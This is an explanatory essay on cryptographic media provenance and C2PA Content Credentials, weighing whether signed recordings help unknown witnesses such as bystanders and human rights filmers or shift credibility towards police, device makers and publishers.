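# Who is believed when device makers and states control media provenance

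## Signed recordings and the question of who is believed

Media provenance is the recorded origin and editing history of a photograph, video or sound file. Camera makers, phone makers and software companies have begun to write this history into the file and sign it cryptographically, so that anyone can later check what made the file and whether it has changed since. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Sony and the BBC. The standard's records are known publicly as Content Credentials. Worry about AI fakes drove much of this work, but the system also changes how people treat genuine recordings. Some now come with proof of origin and many do not, and newspaper readers, editors and judges have to decide how much that difference should matter.

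### Two recordings of one arrest

Suppose that police officers beat a man outside a railway station, and a woman at the bus stop opposite films it. Her phone is four years old, and its camera app doesn't sign recordings. Her fifty-second video begins with the man already on the ground and shows eleven blows. She posts it that night. The next morning, the police publish a twenty-second clip from an officer's body-worn camera. It shows the man swinging an arm and ends before the first blow. The police signed the clip with approved software, and a checking tool marks the signature as trusted.

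Both recordings are genuine, and nobody added anything to the images or removed anything from them. A stranger who checks them with the tool still gets a favourable report on the police clip and no information about the bystander's video. Nothing the tool measures helps settle the dispute between the two sides over how much force the officers used and what came before it.

### Credibility, and what recordings do for it

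Epistemic authority is the standing that leads others to believe a person on some matter without further proof. A police spokesman describing an arrest usually has some. A person suffers a credibility deficit when others believe her less than the evidence for her word warrants. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses this idea to explain what she calls testimonial injustice, in which a hearer's prejudice leads him to give a speaker less credibility than he otherwise would. In the central cases, the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity, such as race, sex or class. Her best-known example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury will not believe a black defendant over his white accuser, although the evidence clears him.

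The bystander may well meet prejudice of that sort. But a viewer who has no prejudice against her can still trust her less because the report on her video is blank. On Fricker's definition, that would be a credibility deficit without a testimonial injustice. It would come closer to an injustice if the people whose phones cannot sign are mostly people whom hearers already doubted, since a rule that looks neutral would then reproduce the old pattern. Fricker also describes the opposite error, credibility excess, which could arise with the police clip. The signature applies to the file, but a viewer can easily treat it as support for the police account of the arrest.

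*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini 2020) explains why a recording can help an unknown witness. People take most of what they know from others' testimony, and recordings help keep that testimony honest in two ways. They correct false testimony, as the Oval Office tapes did with Richard Nixon's in 1974. They also discourage it in advance, because anyone who describes a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it. One of Rini's cases is close to the bystander's position. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. She had recorded him on her phone, and although he denied the accusation both before and after she released the audio, the public did not believe him and he soon resigned. Without the recording, her word might not have been enough against a man of his rank.

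On Rini's account, a recording has this power because viewers treat watching it as almost like seeing the event themselves. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* notes that the viewer need not rely on the person holding the camera, who may not even have noticed what the viewer sees. Rini fears that a run of public disputes over possible fakes will destroy this power and leave recordings, like paintings, "only as reliable as the reputation of their creator".

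People have known for decades that photographs can mislead, and have coped, but Rini argues that deepfakes are a different problem because video grips viewers more than photographs do, and because a faker asked for a second, corroborating recording can now generate one. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that deepfakes are much less concerning because trust in recordings rests on social norms, and that the long history of photographic manipulation offers real precedents. The dispute is partly about the future, and neither side can settle it by argument alone. Both views, though, treat the people and practices behind a recording as important, and a signature attaches a reputation to a recording. Strangers know the reputation of a newspaper or a police force but not that of the woman at the bus stop, so a signature from her phone could at most attach its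 manufacturer's reputation to her recording.

### The coalition and its four tools

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a photo-verification company, founded C2PA in February 2021 as a project of the Linux Foundation. In July 2026 IPTC (2026), which develops technical standards for the news industry, listed the steering committee as Adobe, the BBC, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic, and put the number of other members at over 400. No police force, court or human rights group sits on the committee. C2PA (2025), a paper from the coalition's technical working group, gave eleven committee seats and over 300 participants in September 2025. An anniversary announcement, C2PA (2026), gives a figure of more than 6,000 "members and affiliates", which must describe a much wider group of users.

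The coalition assembled its standard almost entirely from older parts, and four of them carry the rest.

A *hash* is a number that a program computes from the bytes of a file. The usual method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number. The same bytes always give the same number, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash.

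A *signature* uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, for example inside a camera's chip, and makes the public key available to everyone. Software uses the private key to sign a hash of the data. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the data since.

A public key is only a number, so a *certificate* ties it to a name. An organisation called a certificate authority vouches for this tie by issuing and signing the certificate. Web browsers rely on the same arrangement. C2PA explains in an earlier guide that before a site can show that it is secure, an authority must confirm that whoever asked for the certificate controls the site's address.

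The last part is the *trust list*, which names the certificate authorities whose signers a checking tool will report as trusted. C2PA decided to keep its own list rather than use a browser's because it considers provenance a different problem from secure websites.

### One photograph, from lens to reader

A press photographer reaches the station as the ambulance arrives and takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera's software starts a manifest, a signed bundle of statements about the file. The standard calls these statements "assertions." In the worked example in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the camera records information about itself, a thumbnail of the picture, and the hashes that bind the picture to the manifest. The manifest must include an assertion for the actions that produced the file (here, "created") and one for the binding hash. That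 hash covers the whole file except the bytes reserved for the manifest, because a manifest cannot contain a hash of its own finished contents.

The software then gathers the assertions into a structure called the claim, signs it with the camera's private key, and embeds the whole manifest in the JPEG, adding a few kilobytes. The camera can do all this without a network connection.

The signature comes with a chain of certificates. The first belongs to the camera's key, and each later one belongs to the authority that signed the one before. The chain leads up to a root certificate that the checking tool already holds. The chain identifies a product. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the core standard does not attribute content to individuals or organisations, to protect privacy. A photographer or publisher who wants a name attached must use an extension that adds a second signature from a second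 certificate. A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, maintains this extension.

A camera can record the time from its own clock, but the specification treats that time as an unproven claim. To get a trusted timestamp, the software contacts a time-stamping authority over the internet, and the authority signs a statement that this exact file and manifest existed at that moment. If the photographer has no signal, someone can add the timestamp later, as long as the camera's certificate has not expired. Without a timestamp, the manifest no longer counts as valid once the certificate expires. This could happen to a photograph that sits on a memory card for years before anyone thinks it important.

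The newspaper's picture desk crops the photograph and darkens its corners. C2PA's implementation guidance covers a very similar case. The editing program writes a new manifest, which records that it opened the photographer's original and lists the crop and the darkening. The new manifest includes the old one as an "ingredient". A reader cannot check the old manifest against the original picture, because the cropped file no longer contains the original pixels. So the editing program checks the original when opening it and stores the result in the manifest it signs. The reader then relies on the newspaper's software as well as the camera.

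If the desk had cropped the file in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the file would no longer have matched its hash. The newspaper could still sign the cropped file again with a newer tool, and according to C2PA's public explainer, whoever signs it is then also responsible for the unrecorded crop.

The chain often breaks after the newspaper publishes the picture, because social networks routinely recompress pictures and drop the data attached to them. Changing a single bit invalidates the binding, and Simmons and Winograd (2024) warn in *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* that if a platform raised an alarm at every innocent alteration, its users would soon learn to ignore alarms. They propose a watermark that leads back to the manifest in an online store; their employer, Verance, sells watermarking technology. C2PA supports this approach and also lookup by "fingerprint",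 a rough numerical description of the picture that survives resizing. IPTC believes neither method will ever give perfect protection against malicious actors.

Finally, a reader opens the picture in a checking tool, such as a browser plug-in or a verification website. The tool recomputes the file's hash, tests the signature, checks the dates and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, and follows the certificate chain towards its trust list. Most readers never do this. According to IPTC, nothing shows Content Credentials to the public by default. LinkedIn displays an icon that opens the details, but it strips the data from the copy it serves, so a sceptical user cannot check that copy with another tool.

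### Well-formed, valid, trusted

The C2PA specification's chapter on trust defines three grades for a manifest. A manifest is *well-formed* if its contents follow the rules of the format. It is *valid* if, in addition, nobody has changed it since signing, the signature verifies, the signing happened while the certificate was in force, and the issuer had not revoked that certificate. A valid manifest is *trusted* if the signer's certificate also leads to an authority that the tool accepts. The file itself is a valid asset only if the hash of its content still matches a valid or trusted manifest.

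A valid manifest is therefore trusted only if someone on the list has vouched for its signer, regardless of what the picture shows. A competent programmer could issue herself a certificate and use it to sign the bystander's video. The manifest would be valid and its mathematics as sound as Sony's, but the tool would report her as an untrusted signer.

In principle, users have some say over which signers their tools trust. Every checking tool must include C2PA's list for this kind of signing. The specification recommends that tools let users add other lists, and permits tools to offer a private "address book" of individual signers the user trusts. Tool makers may not fill that address book in advance. An address book would suit a newsroom that works with the same freelancers every week, but it does little to help people judge a video from a stranger, which is when they most want help.

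Trust in this sense can also lapse for reasons unrelated to the photograph. C2PA ran an interim list before the current one and froze it on 1 January 2026. Tools may still accept signatures made under the interim list but don't have to, so one tool may show a genuine picture from an early signing camera as trusted while another does not.

### What a valid signature cannot show

C2PA states in its explainer that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". Simmons and Winograd make the same distinction for broadcast news, where an authentic clip is one faithful to the original, regardless of what happened in front of the camera.

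Staging is the clearest example. If the officers had acted out a calm arrest for the body-worn camera an hour later, the camera would have signed the performance correctly. Selection can also mislead when the equipment works properly. Every frame of the police clip is accurate, but the clip ends before the first blow.

Signed captions can also be false. A manifest can include a caption, a place and a date, but the signature shows only that nobody changed them after signing. C2PA's guidance gives the example of Mallory, who takes an old video of civil unrest, strips out the maker's manifest, signs the file himself and passes it off as footage of a recent event. His new manifest can be cryptographically valid. A suspicious editor catches him only because the maker had stored a copy of her own manifest years before, with an earlier timestamp.

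Photographed screens are an even harder problem. If someone points a signing camera at a good monitor showing an AI-generated video of a beating, the camera will correctly record that it captured that light at that time. Unless the hardware can tell a flat display from a real street, it will produce a signed recording of a fake.

The explainer describes the icon on a checked file as a signal that the asset and its provenance are "authentic and intact". This is accurate under C2PA's definition of authenticity, a set of facts that a tool can verify as free from tampering. But most people scrolling past the police clip won't know that definition and will read "authentic" as "this is what happened".

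Even within those limits, experts disagree about how much the signature establishes. C2PA says in its FAQs that faking Content Credentials is infeasible without breaking current cryptography. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a summary of a technical study of the standard, concludes that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism or legal evidence. Both can be right, since most attacks on such a system bypass the cryptography.

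### Who has a hand in the result

The report that reaches the stranger comparing the two recordings depends on decisions by several parties, none of whom was at the station.

Camera and phone makers choose which devices sign. IPTC's mid-2026 list of products includes professional cameras from Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony, and Google's Pixel phones. Canon offers its system specifically to news organisations. Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds provenance data to pictures that its owner has edited with AI, which doesn't help a witness whose pictures are unedited. Certificate authorities issue and can revoke certificates. C2PA decides which authorities are on its list and, through its conformance programme, which products may get certificates from them.

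Platforms decide whether the manifest survives an upload and whether anyone sees it. Publishers have unusual freedom to replace it. IPTC currently advises newsrooms to strip all earlier manifests when they publish and sign a new one containing only what they will vouch for, because tools for removing single details are still rare and revealing a source's location can endanger that person. The advice makes sense for a newspaper, but other institutions can follow it too. If the police did, their clip would still carry a trusted signature, and viewers would find no record of the longer recording it came from.

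In the example, the government both employs the officers and can pass laws on provenance. One use C2PA proposes is helping a state enforce a rule that advertisers and influencers must disclose retouched bodies. Courts decide whether a signature makes a recording easier to admit as evidence and how much the lack of one counts against a recording.

The industry's own documents support opposite expectations. C2PA's explainer describes an intended use in which a human rights defender films police violence at a protest with a device that signs, passes the footage to an organisation that removes identifying details, and so has a better chance of getting it admitted in court. The main difference between her and the woman at the bus stop is her phone. The same explainer answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that the coalition does not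 intend a two-tier system. IPTC anticipates that audiences may become more suspicious of such media, and hopes that the absence of the data will one day itself be a warning.

On one view, signing gives unknown witnesses a proof of origin they never had, which works whether or not anyone knows or likes them. On the rival view, it shifts authority over what is believed towards device makers, certifiers and publishers, and leaves bystanders with less credibility than they had when no recordings were signed.

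## The case that signing helps unknown witnesses

The view that signing helps unknown witnesses is older than C2PA. It developed among human rights groups, which had a lot of genuine footage that people kept calling fake.

Much of that footage came from Syria. By March 2014 people there had produced more than half a million videos that might document abuses, according to *How An Eyewitness Mode Helps Activists (and Others) Be Trusted* (Gregory, 2014). Sam Gregory was then programme director of WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights. Few of the videos had a maker anyone abroad could identify, and most had hardly any viewers. When a video did find an audience, people often denied what it showed. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) says he began working on the problem in about 2011, amid a "profusion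 of claims" that real footage from places like Syria was false.

Filmers had little evidence with which to answer doubters. Their videos usually reached social media without the time and location data that might have backed them up. In *eyeWitness app launches to verify atrocity crimes*, Wendy Betts, who directed a project on such footage at the International Bar Association, complained that very little could be done with videos in that state. Not every doubter acted in bad faith. Gregory conceded in 2014 that false images also travelled fast, and pointed to clips of unrest that might have come from Venezuela, Colombia or Mexico. A viewer in London who couldn't tell a new video from a recycled one had some reason to distrust both.

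A stranger's video can overcome denial without a signature, but verifying it takes a lot of work. When a video of an execution spread online with the rumour that it came from Cameroon, the Cameroonian government dismissed the claim. *Digital evidence opens doors to human rights probes* (2019), an article on the science news site SciDev.Net, describes how BBC Africa Eye journalists proved the video was filmed there. They matched the hills in the background to satellite pictures, narrowed the date by checking which buildings appeared in which pictures, and worked out the season from shadows. They also matched a name spoken in the video to a Facebook profile. The government had to accept the finding. Very few videos get that kind of attention, so the human rights groups wanted the phone to do part of the work during filming.

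### From InformaCam to an "eyewitness mode"

Nieman Lab reported in 2013 that WITNESS and the Guardian Project, which writes security software for phones, had won $320,000 from the Knight Foundation for this work. Late that year they released an app called InformaCam.

Every camera sensor has its own pattern of noise, and Guardian Project's *CameraV app and the InformaCam System* says the app generated a key from that pattern on first use. Guardian Project's *Four Ways InformaCam Powers Mobile Media Verification* (2014) explains that the app then watched for new photos and videos from the phone's ordinary camera. It would not import old ones, so nobody could use it to give an old clip a fresh record. It added readings from the phone's sensors, such as location, movement and outdoor temperature, and sent everything over a secure connection to a repository. People there could use open tools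 to confirm that nobody had altered the file, and could compare the readings with the scene.

WITNESS's *Secure SmartCam* warns that journalists and judges verify a video with the same information that repressive regimes use to find the person who made it. So users would choose whether to record the extra data, and journalists would strip it out before publishing.

Before the app's release, Poynter (2013) pointed out its other weakness, that it would not help accidental witnesses because they would have had to install it and set it up in advance. The developers responded by publishing their data format, J3M, and pressing camera and platform makers to adopt it or something similar.

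Gregory's 2014 article is the fullest statement of that campaign. His example is George Holliday, who filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King in 1991. Gregory wrote that a similar witness today won't have a dedicated human rights app, and that having one may single him out as an activist when he is in danger. He wanted "anyone who happens to become a first-hand witness" to be believed more readily, so he proposed an optional "eyewitness" or "proof" mode in the ordinary camera, on Android, and on services such as YouTube and Facebook. The phone would attach the data and a way to check the file's integrity. Independent "notary" servers would record that those pixels existed at that time, and an escrow service would keep the sensitive data encrypted for people the filmer chose. Gregory thought human rights alone would never persuade the companies, so he also made a commercial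 case, with examples such as insurance claims and news footage of tornadoes.

The companies did not take it up. Gregory's group talked to several of them, including Apple in about 2016, and he now says they were too early. InformaCam became ProofMode, and by 2019 there were a number of similar tools, according to WITNESS's *Ticks Or It Didn't Happen* (2019).

### eyeWitness to Atrocities and the graves in South Kivu

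Recordings from one of those tools, eyeWitness to Atrocities, have been used in a criminal trial. The International Bar Association, a worldwide body of lawyers, began work in 2011 on an app that would satisfy courts, and launched it in 2015. InformaCam's makers had planned to let anyone run a repository, whereas eyeWitness keeps everything under one organisation.

Betts described the app's controls to the news site JusticeInfo in *Mass atrocities?*. The app records when and where the user films, and does not let her alter that data or edit the images. It encrypts the images and keeps them out of the phone's gallery, where a soldier searching the phone might look. She must send a recording to the organisation's server before she can share it with anyone, so the server holds a master copy that anyone can compare with later versions. Volunteer lawyers then review and catalogue the footage for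 courts and investigators, although Betts says the filmer decides whether and how to share it. A "panic button" wipes both the recordings and the app, according to *Innovating Justice* (2015) on the blog Justice in Conflict.

The test came in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In May 2012 fighters of the FDLR, a Rwandan Hutu rebel group, attacked two villages in South Kivu because they suspected the villagers of supporting a rival militia. They killed 14 people in Lumenje and, nine days later, 34 in Kamananga, according to an account of the judgment in a journal from CERDHO (2025), a human rights centre at the Catholic University of Bukavu. A military tribunal sitting in the town of Kalehe tried two FDLR commanders, Gilbert Ndayambaje and Evariste Nizeyimana, from 23 August to 6 September 2018.

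In July 2017, five years after the killings, one of the victims' lawyers filmed mass graves in the villages using techniques taught by WITNESS, and the team collected information with the eyeWitness app on these missions. The images did not show the attacks. The victims' side showed the tribunal an extract to prove, among other things, the extent of the graves, because the judges could not visit them for security reasons. Daniele Perissi of TRIAL International, a Swiss organisation that supported the victims, said in *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time* that such images are sometimes the judges' only access to a distant crime scene.

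The lawyers relied on the app's record of time and place, its check that nobody had altered the files, and the chain of custody on the eyeWitness server to authenticate the images. The material also went through a verification procedure that WITNESS calls rigorous in *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo*. Before the app's first appearance in court, TRIAL International and WITNESS had trained Congolese judges and lawyers to recognise authentic digital images. TRIAL International was also helping the victims' lawyers with their strategy, so an organisation on one side of the case had taught judges and lawyers how to assess that side's kind of evidence.

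On 21 September the tribunal convicted both men of murder and torture as crimes against humanity, and of looting and burning as war crimes. It sentenced them to life in prison and ordered them to compensate the victims.

How much the images contributed is uncertain. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, whose lawyers had worked on the app since it began, called the footage central to the convictions in *Pro Bono Project Leads to Crimes Against Humanity Ruling in the DRC* (2018). JusticeInfo was more careful, since the written judgment was still unavailable months later. The footage cannot have been enough by itself. Pictures of graves in 2017 may show that many people died, but they can't show who killed them in 2012 or who gave the orders, and a hundred victims were parties to the case. In TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities* (2019), Betts herself says that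 such material "cannot stand alone in a trial" and has to accompany other evidence, such as testimony and documents. She gives this verdict as an example of the combination working. Lawyers who worked on the case agree in Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes*. Prosecutors of crimes against humanity must also prove a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and a signed video does not help them if its content is irrelevant.

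The case is good evidence that a court will accept a phone recording whose custody an outside body controls. It is weaker evidence that signing helps unknown witnesses, because the person filming was a lawyer who had training and the support of three international organisations. It still gives that claim some support. A victims' lawyer has an obvious interest in the outcome, and a court could fairly have asked whether the graves were where the lawyer placed them. The app provided evidence of their location that did not depend on the lawyer's word.

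### The argument in steps

Stripped of its history, the human rights case for signing goes like this:

1. People believe a known reporter's footage because of the reporter's reputation, and a stranger has no reputation for them to go on.
2. A signature made at capture does not depend on the reputation of whoever holds the camera.
3. So a signature helps the stranger most.

The first step is true, but more so in some situations than others. The public believed Junichi Fukuda's accuser because of an ordinary, unsigned phone recording, and such recordings still often lead people to believe strangers. The step is most true when a powerful party denies the event and viewers have heard enough about fakes to take the denial seriously. The Syrian filmers were in that position well before AI video was convincing.

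The second step needs more care, because the viewer still has to trust whoever built the app and guards the server or the keys. The judges in Kalehe had to trust the International Bar Association's system instead of the lawyer's account of the place and date. Hamilton and Okeowo (2025) argue in *Digital Evidence* that as the collection of digital evidence became a profession, frontline communities lost expertise and the power to verify to institutions in the Global North. A defender of signing can accept this and reply that an unknown witness can at least rely on the system's reputation, on the same terms as everyone else. That reply holds for doubts about whether a file is genuine. In the Cameroonian case, a signature with a location could have settled where and when somebody filmed the execution, but could not have identified the killers.

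To illustrate the third step with invented figures, suppose a valid signature turns up twenty times as often on genuine recordings as on fakes. By Bayes' rule, a viewer should then multiply the odds that a signed recording is genuine by twenty. If he gave a news agency's picture a 95 per cent chance of being genuine, the signature raises that to 99.7. If he gave a stranger's picture a 50 per cent chance, it rises to about 95. The human rights argument is strongest in this case, because the stranger gains 45 points while the agency gains less than five. The argument is weaker for a witness the viewer already strongly doubts. A picture that starts at 1 per cent reaches only about 17, so the viewer will still think it is probably fake. Any signature that falls short of certainty produces the same pattern.

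This argument depends on unknown witnesses signing their footage, and so far few have. By mid-2019 eyeWitness had about 11,000 downloads and 7,000 submissions, when YouTube held more than four million videos of the Syrian war. By its tenth anniversary in 2025 the total had reached 85,000 photos, videos and sound recordings, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog, and the organisation had run more than 900 training sessions. Betts has said the organisation prefers to work through local groups that already document crimes. That is a sensible way to get usable evidence, but it favours people who already have an organisation behind them.

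### When the phone maker does the vouching

People who used the early tools could choose whom to rely on. InformaCam sent its files to "trusted destinations", and RFE/RL contrasted this with services owned by big technology companies, which could be pressured to hand over information. According to Guardian Project's *Access Prize 2014 submission*, WITNESS and the International Bar Association were each setting up a repository by 2014, and the developers intended other groups to do the same. eyeWitness offered only its own server, but a filmer who distrusted it could use a different app.

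In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image, an iPhone 18 Pro feature in which the camera sensor signs the raw photograph and Apple's servers later check it and sign a viewable copy. Gregory, who had stepped down as head of WITNESS a few weeks earlier, called this "welcome news". Apple had briefed him before the launch, but his approval still matters because he has spent over a decade on the ways such systems can hurt their users, and he says the feature leaves questions open.

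He credits Apple on three points. First, the proof starts in the sensor, which he considers the most reliable method yet for showing that a photo records what was in front of the lens. Second, trust in the picture does not depend on the photographer's identity, and Apple does not need the location data that made InformaCam risky. Third, Apple can respond if somebody breaks the system. The second point matters most for an unknown witness, because every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature, whether a prize-winning photographer or a frightened passer-by took it.

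A signature from the phone's maker also solves the problem that Gregory raised with Holliday, because owning an iPhone doesn't make anyone look like an activist. But the owner can no longer choose who vouches for her. If pictures from one camera drift too far from what its sensor should produce, Apple can revoke every image from that sensor. It judges this drift partly with an AI model whose workings it keeps private. Gregory finds the secrecy defensible because publishing the model would help forgers. The lawyers from the Congo case warn, however, that parties to a trial may ask how software works, and that failing to explain it can put the evidence at risk. They also advise groups to ask whether the organisation behind a tool can support them through years of proceedings. eyeWitness has lawyers who catalogue footage and prepare it for a particular court, but a bystander with a signed iPhone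 photo has to find her own lawyer.

She must also have chosen the mode beforehand, because Reference Image is optional and the camera has to restart in a special state before it will sign. Gregory's 2014 proposal was also optional, but it let users opt in either before filming or before sharing. This difference matters little to a photojournalist, who can prepare. The woman at the bus stop would have needed to opt in before sharing, because the blows had already begun by the time she knew that her recording mattered.

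## The case that signing favours institutions

The woman at the bus stop loses nothing on the day the first phones begin to sign. Her video still shows eleven blows, and anyone who would have believed it last year can believe it now. So people who think signing will hurt her have to explain how a proof that others acquire can take credibility away from her. Their best explanation has three premises:

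1. Viewers and platforms will come to expect signatures, and will doubt recordings that lack them.
2. Police forces, newsrooms and owners of expensive phones will find it easier to sign than bystanders and dissidents will.
3. Whoever keeps the list of trusted signers can decide whose signatures count.

If all this is true, signing moves epistemic authority towards whoever runs the system, at the expense of unknown witnesses.

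### How the premises fit together

If viewers never come to expect signatures, signing makes the police clip more credible without making the bystander's video less so. Viewers who compare the two might still believe the police, but those who see only her video have no new reason to doubt it. If everyone can sign as easily as the police, everyone can meet the expectation. If nobody controls the list, the disadvantage falls on people with old phones and fades as those phones wear out, and no company or government gains a say over who is believed. Even in a country where every new phone can sign, whoever controls the list can make access unequal again by refusing certificates to an app that dissidents favour.

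As signing spreads, even a viewer without any prejudice has reason to doubt unsigned recordings. Suppose, as in the previous section, that signatures are twenty times as common on genuine recordings as on fakes. If 2 per cent of genuine recordings and 0.1 per cent of fakes are signed, almost everything is unsigned, so a missing signature should lower a viewer's estimate that a stranger's video is genuine only from 50 per cent to 49.5. If signing spreads to 90 per cent of genuine recordings and 4.5 per cent of fakes, the ratio is still twenty to one, but a missing signature should lower the same estimate from 50 per cent to about 9.5.

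If a viewer knew that the person filming had a phone that couldn't sign videos, he would have no reason to trust her video less for being unsigned, because a genuine video from that phone would be unsigned too. But he usually has only her word about the phone, and a forger can make the same claim, so whether he believes her again depends on a reputation she doesn't have.

Later developments or findings could undermine each premise. The premise about expectation fails if signing stays rare, or if experiments show that viewers judge unsigned recordings as they did before and platforms rank them no lower. The premise about unequal access fails if cheap phones come to sign recordings by default, even offline. Control of the list matters much less if the checking tools people use accept several independent lists, or if app makers rejected by C2PA can appeal to someone outside it.

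In mid-2026 the premise that people expect media to be signed was still a forecast. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, reported that a photo-analysis service was finding signatures on fewer than one image in a thousand, and that nearly all the signed images were AI-generated. But he supports the standard, and he thinks it can succeed only when every camera and phone signs, so that an unsigned photo is "rare and suspicious". Hyperdimensional's *Deepfakes and the Art of the Possible*, which also favours verification, predicts that people will over time assume that anything not verified as real is AI-generated. This is awkward for supporters, because the wide adoption that would make signatures useful would also make their absence damaging.

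### Fourteen dilemmas

WITNESS set out most of this argument in *Ticks Or It Didn't Happen*, more than a year before C2PA existed. Its researchers interviewed 21 people, including toolmakers, lawyers, forensic experts and human rights workers, and reviewed seven tools: four commercial ones, the open-source apps ProofMode and Tella, and eyeWitness to Atrocities. WITNESS had helped create ProofMode, so it was not opposed to such tools. It organised its findings into fourteen dilemmas, ranging from surveillance to the cost of forensic experts. Interviews like these can show how a harm might come about, but not how often it will, and the study did not test viewers.

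The toolmakers told WITNESS that they meant signing to be an optional extra signal and did not want people to distrust anyone who had not signed. WITNESS feared that regulators or the public would come to expect signing, creating a "ratchet effect" that raises the standard of proof for people who cannot safely meet it. Its example is close to the arrest outside the station. Amber Authenticate, a commercial tool, worked mainly with American police and built its technology into their body-worn cameras. It stored a fingerprint of an officer's footage on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, but a protester filming the same officer had no equivalent.

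The tools worked best on newer phones with a satellite position, an internet connection and an operating system that the app could check, and most worked only in English. A witness might also forget to use the app under stress, a problem Tella's developers ran into. Tella at first added supporting data to pictures from the phone's ordinary camera as well as from its own, but it left the ordinary camera's data unencrypted. The groups using Tella thought this was too dangerous, so the developers switched the feature off. After that, a user who used the ordinary camera by mistake got no supporting data.

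WITNESS called another dilemma "Voices could be both chilled and enhanced", and gave cases of both. Muhammad Najem, a fifteen-year-old Syrian, had been accused on Twitter of lying about his location. He recorded a 56-second appeal to Donald Trump with the commercial app Truepic and posted a link to its verification page, and Al Jazeera and other large broadcasters then used the video. But Yemeni activists who used the app Tella turned off its data collection completely because they feared the data would identify them. People in their position may film and not share, or not film at all. If others around them sign their recordings, viewers may also dismiss the few unsigned ones they do release. WITNESS expected newsrooms to add to the pressure, since an editor afraid of publishing a fake can refuse footage without supporting data.

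It also raised the possibility that states would make authentication compulsory. Tanzania had already required social media journalists and bloggers with large followings to register and pay about two million shillings in fees, which drove many of them offline. A rule that only authenticated footage may be published would work similarly, and a government could present it as a measure against fake news.

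The dilemma about checkmarks is that they might "work too well". After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, a picture of a flooded McDonald's went viral with a false caption. The picture was real, but it came from a 2009 art installation. A checkmark would have correctly confirmed that the photograph was unaltered, and so made the caption more convincing. Viewers also read more into a mark than it means. When Twitter gave its blue tick to Jason Kessler, the white supremacist who organised the 2017 Charlottesville rally, people took it as approval, though it only confirmed his identity, and Twitter suspended the programme. YouTube found that nearly a third of its users misunderstood its own badge in the same way. WITNESS worried that people who see a mark will stop checking for themselves.

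In the example of the arrest, such a mark could make the police account look more credible and the bystander's unmarked video look as if it had failed a test.

### How C2PA rated the harms

C2PA covers most of these worries in its own documents, through an exercise it calls harms modelling. By its account, a task force first listed the standard's purposes and everyone it might affect, including people who never use it. The task force then catalogued and rated possible harms, and finally proposed a response to each. It adapted the method from a Microsoft framework and from human rights assessments by the consultancy BSR.

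The task force gave each harm a rating from low to high, with steps between, on five questions. They were how severe the harm would be, how many people it would reach, how likely it was, how often it would happen, and how far it would fall hardest on vulnerable groups. Earlier versions considered initial adoption, wide adoption and ongoing maintenance as separate scenarios. The version in use, C2PA (2024), has a single set of ratings. These are the ones that bear most directly on the three premises:

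| Potential harm | Severity | Scale | Likelihood | Frequency | Impact on vulnerable groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old devices or limited internet access shut people out | High | High | High | High | High |
| Costs and the trust list shut out tools made for small communities | Moderate | High | High | High | Moderate |
| Police or others combine provenance data with other records to target people | High | High | Moderate | High | High |
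| Someone searches provenance data in bulk, for example by location | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Automated systems misread the signals, and those affected cannot appeal | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| People cannot contest an inaccurate or misleading result | High | High | High | High | High |
| People take unsigned recordings to be false | High | High | High | High | High |

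Seven harms in the full table have the top rating on every question. The four not shown here are some people's accounts getting a fairer hearing than others', overconfidence in technical signals, existing inequalities of power growing wider, and a two-tier system of trust that undermines small publishers. None of the seven is a form of surveillance. The task force considered surveillance serious but thought police and location searches only moderately likely.

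The ratings show that people inside the coalition took the case against signing seriously, but they are weak evidence that its predictions will come true. The task force set the ratings through an internal process, in consultation with experts, when few cameras could sign. It also gave the top rating to so many harms that the rating does little to rank them. And a single set of ratings can't show whether doubt about unsigned recordings would grow as signing spread, which is the most important question for the argument.

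In its first list of mitigations, from December 2021, C2PA answered the worry about exclusion by pointing out that people who could not get a certificate could issue their own. That remedy lost most of its value when version 2.0 of the standard tied trust to C2PA's own list and limited signing to hardware and software products, because self-issued certificates no longer earn trust. C2PA acknowledges that the change may put "higher barriers" in front of individuals and small organisations that want to sign for themselves. There were good reasons for the change, since a system that trusted self-issued certificates would trust forgers too, but it removed the option meant for people who could not get a certificate and made trust depend on C2PA's list.

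### A critic inside the coalition

WITNESS strongly influenced the harm ratings. According to *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025), it joined C2PA at the outset in 2021, co-chairs the task force on threats and harms, and led the harm assessment. It also held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. The coalition publishes the ratings under its name, but because of WITNESS's role they are not quite an admission by Adobe or Google against their own interest.

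WITNESS had explained in the 2019 study why it got involved early. The study opens with a problem named after David Collingridge, a writer on the control of technology. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, changing it is difficult and expensive. WITNESS judged that someone would build provenance into phones and platforms whether or not human rights groups took part, and it preferred to argue while the design could still be changed.

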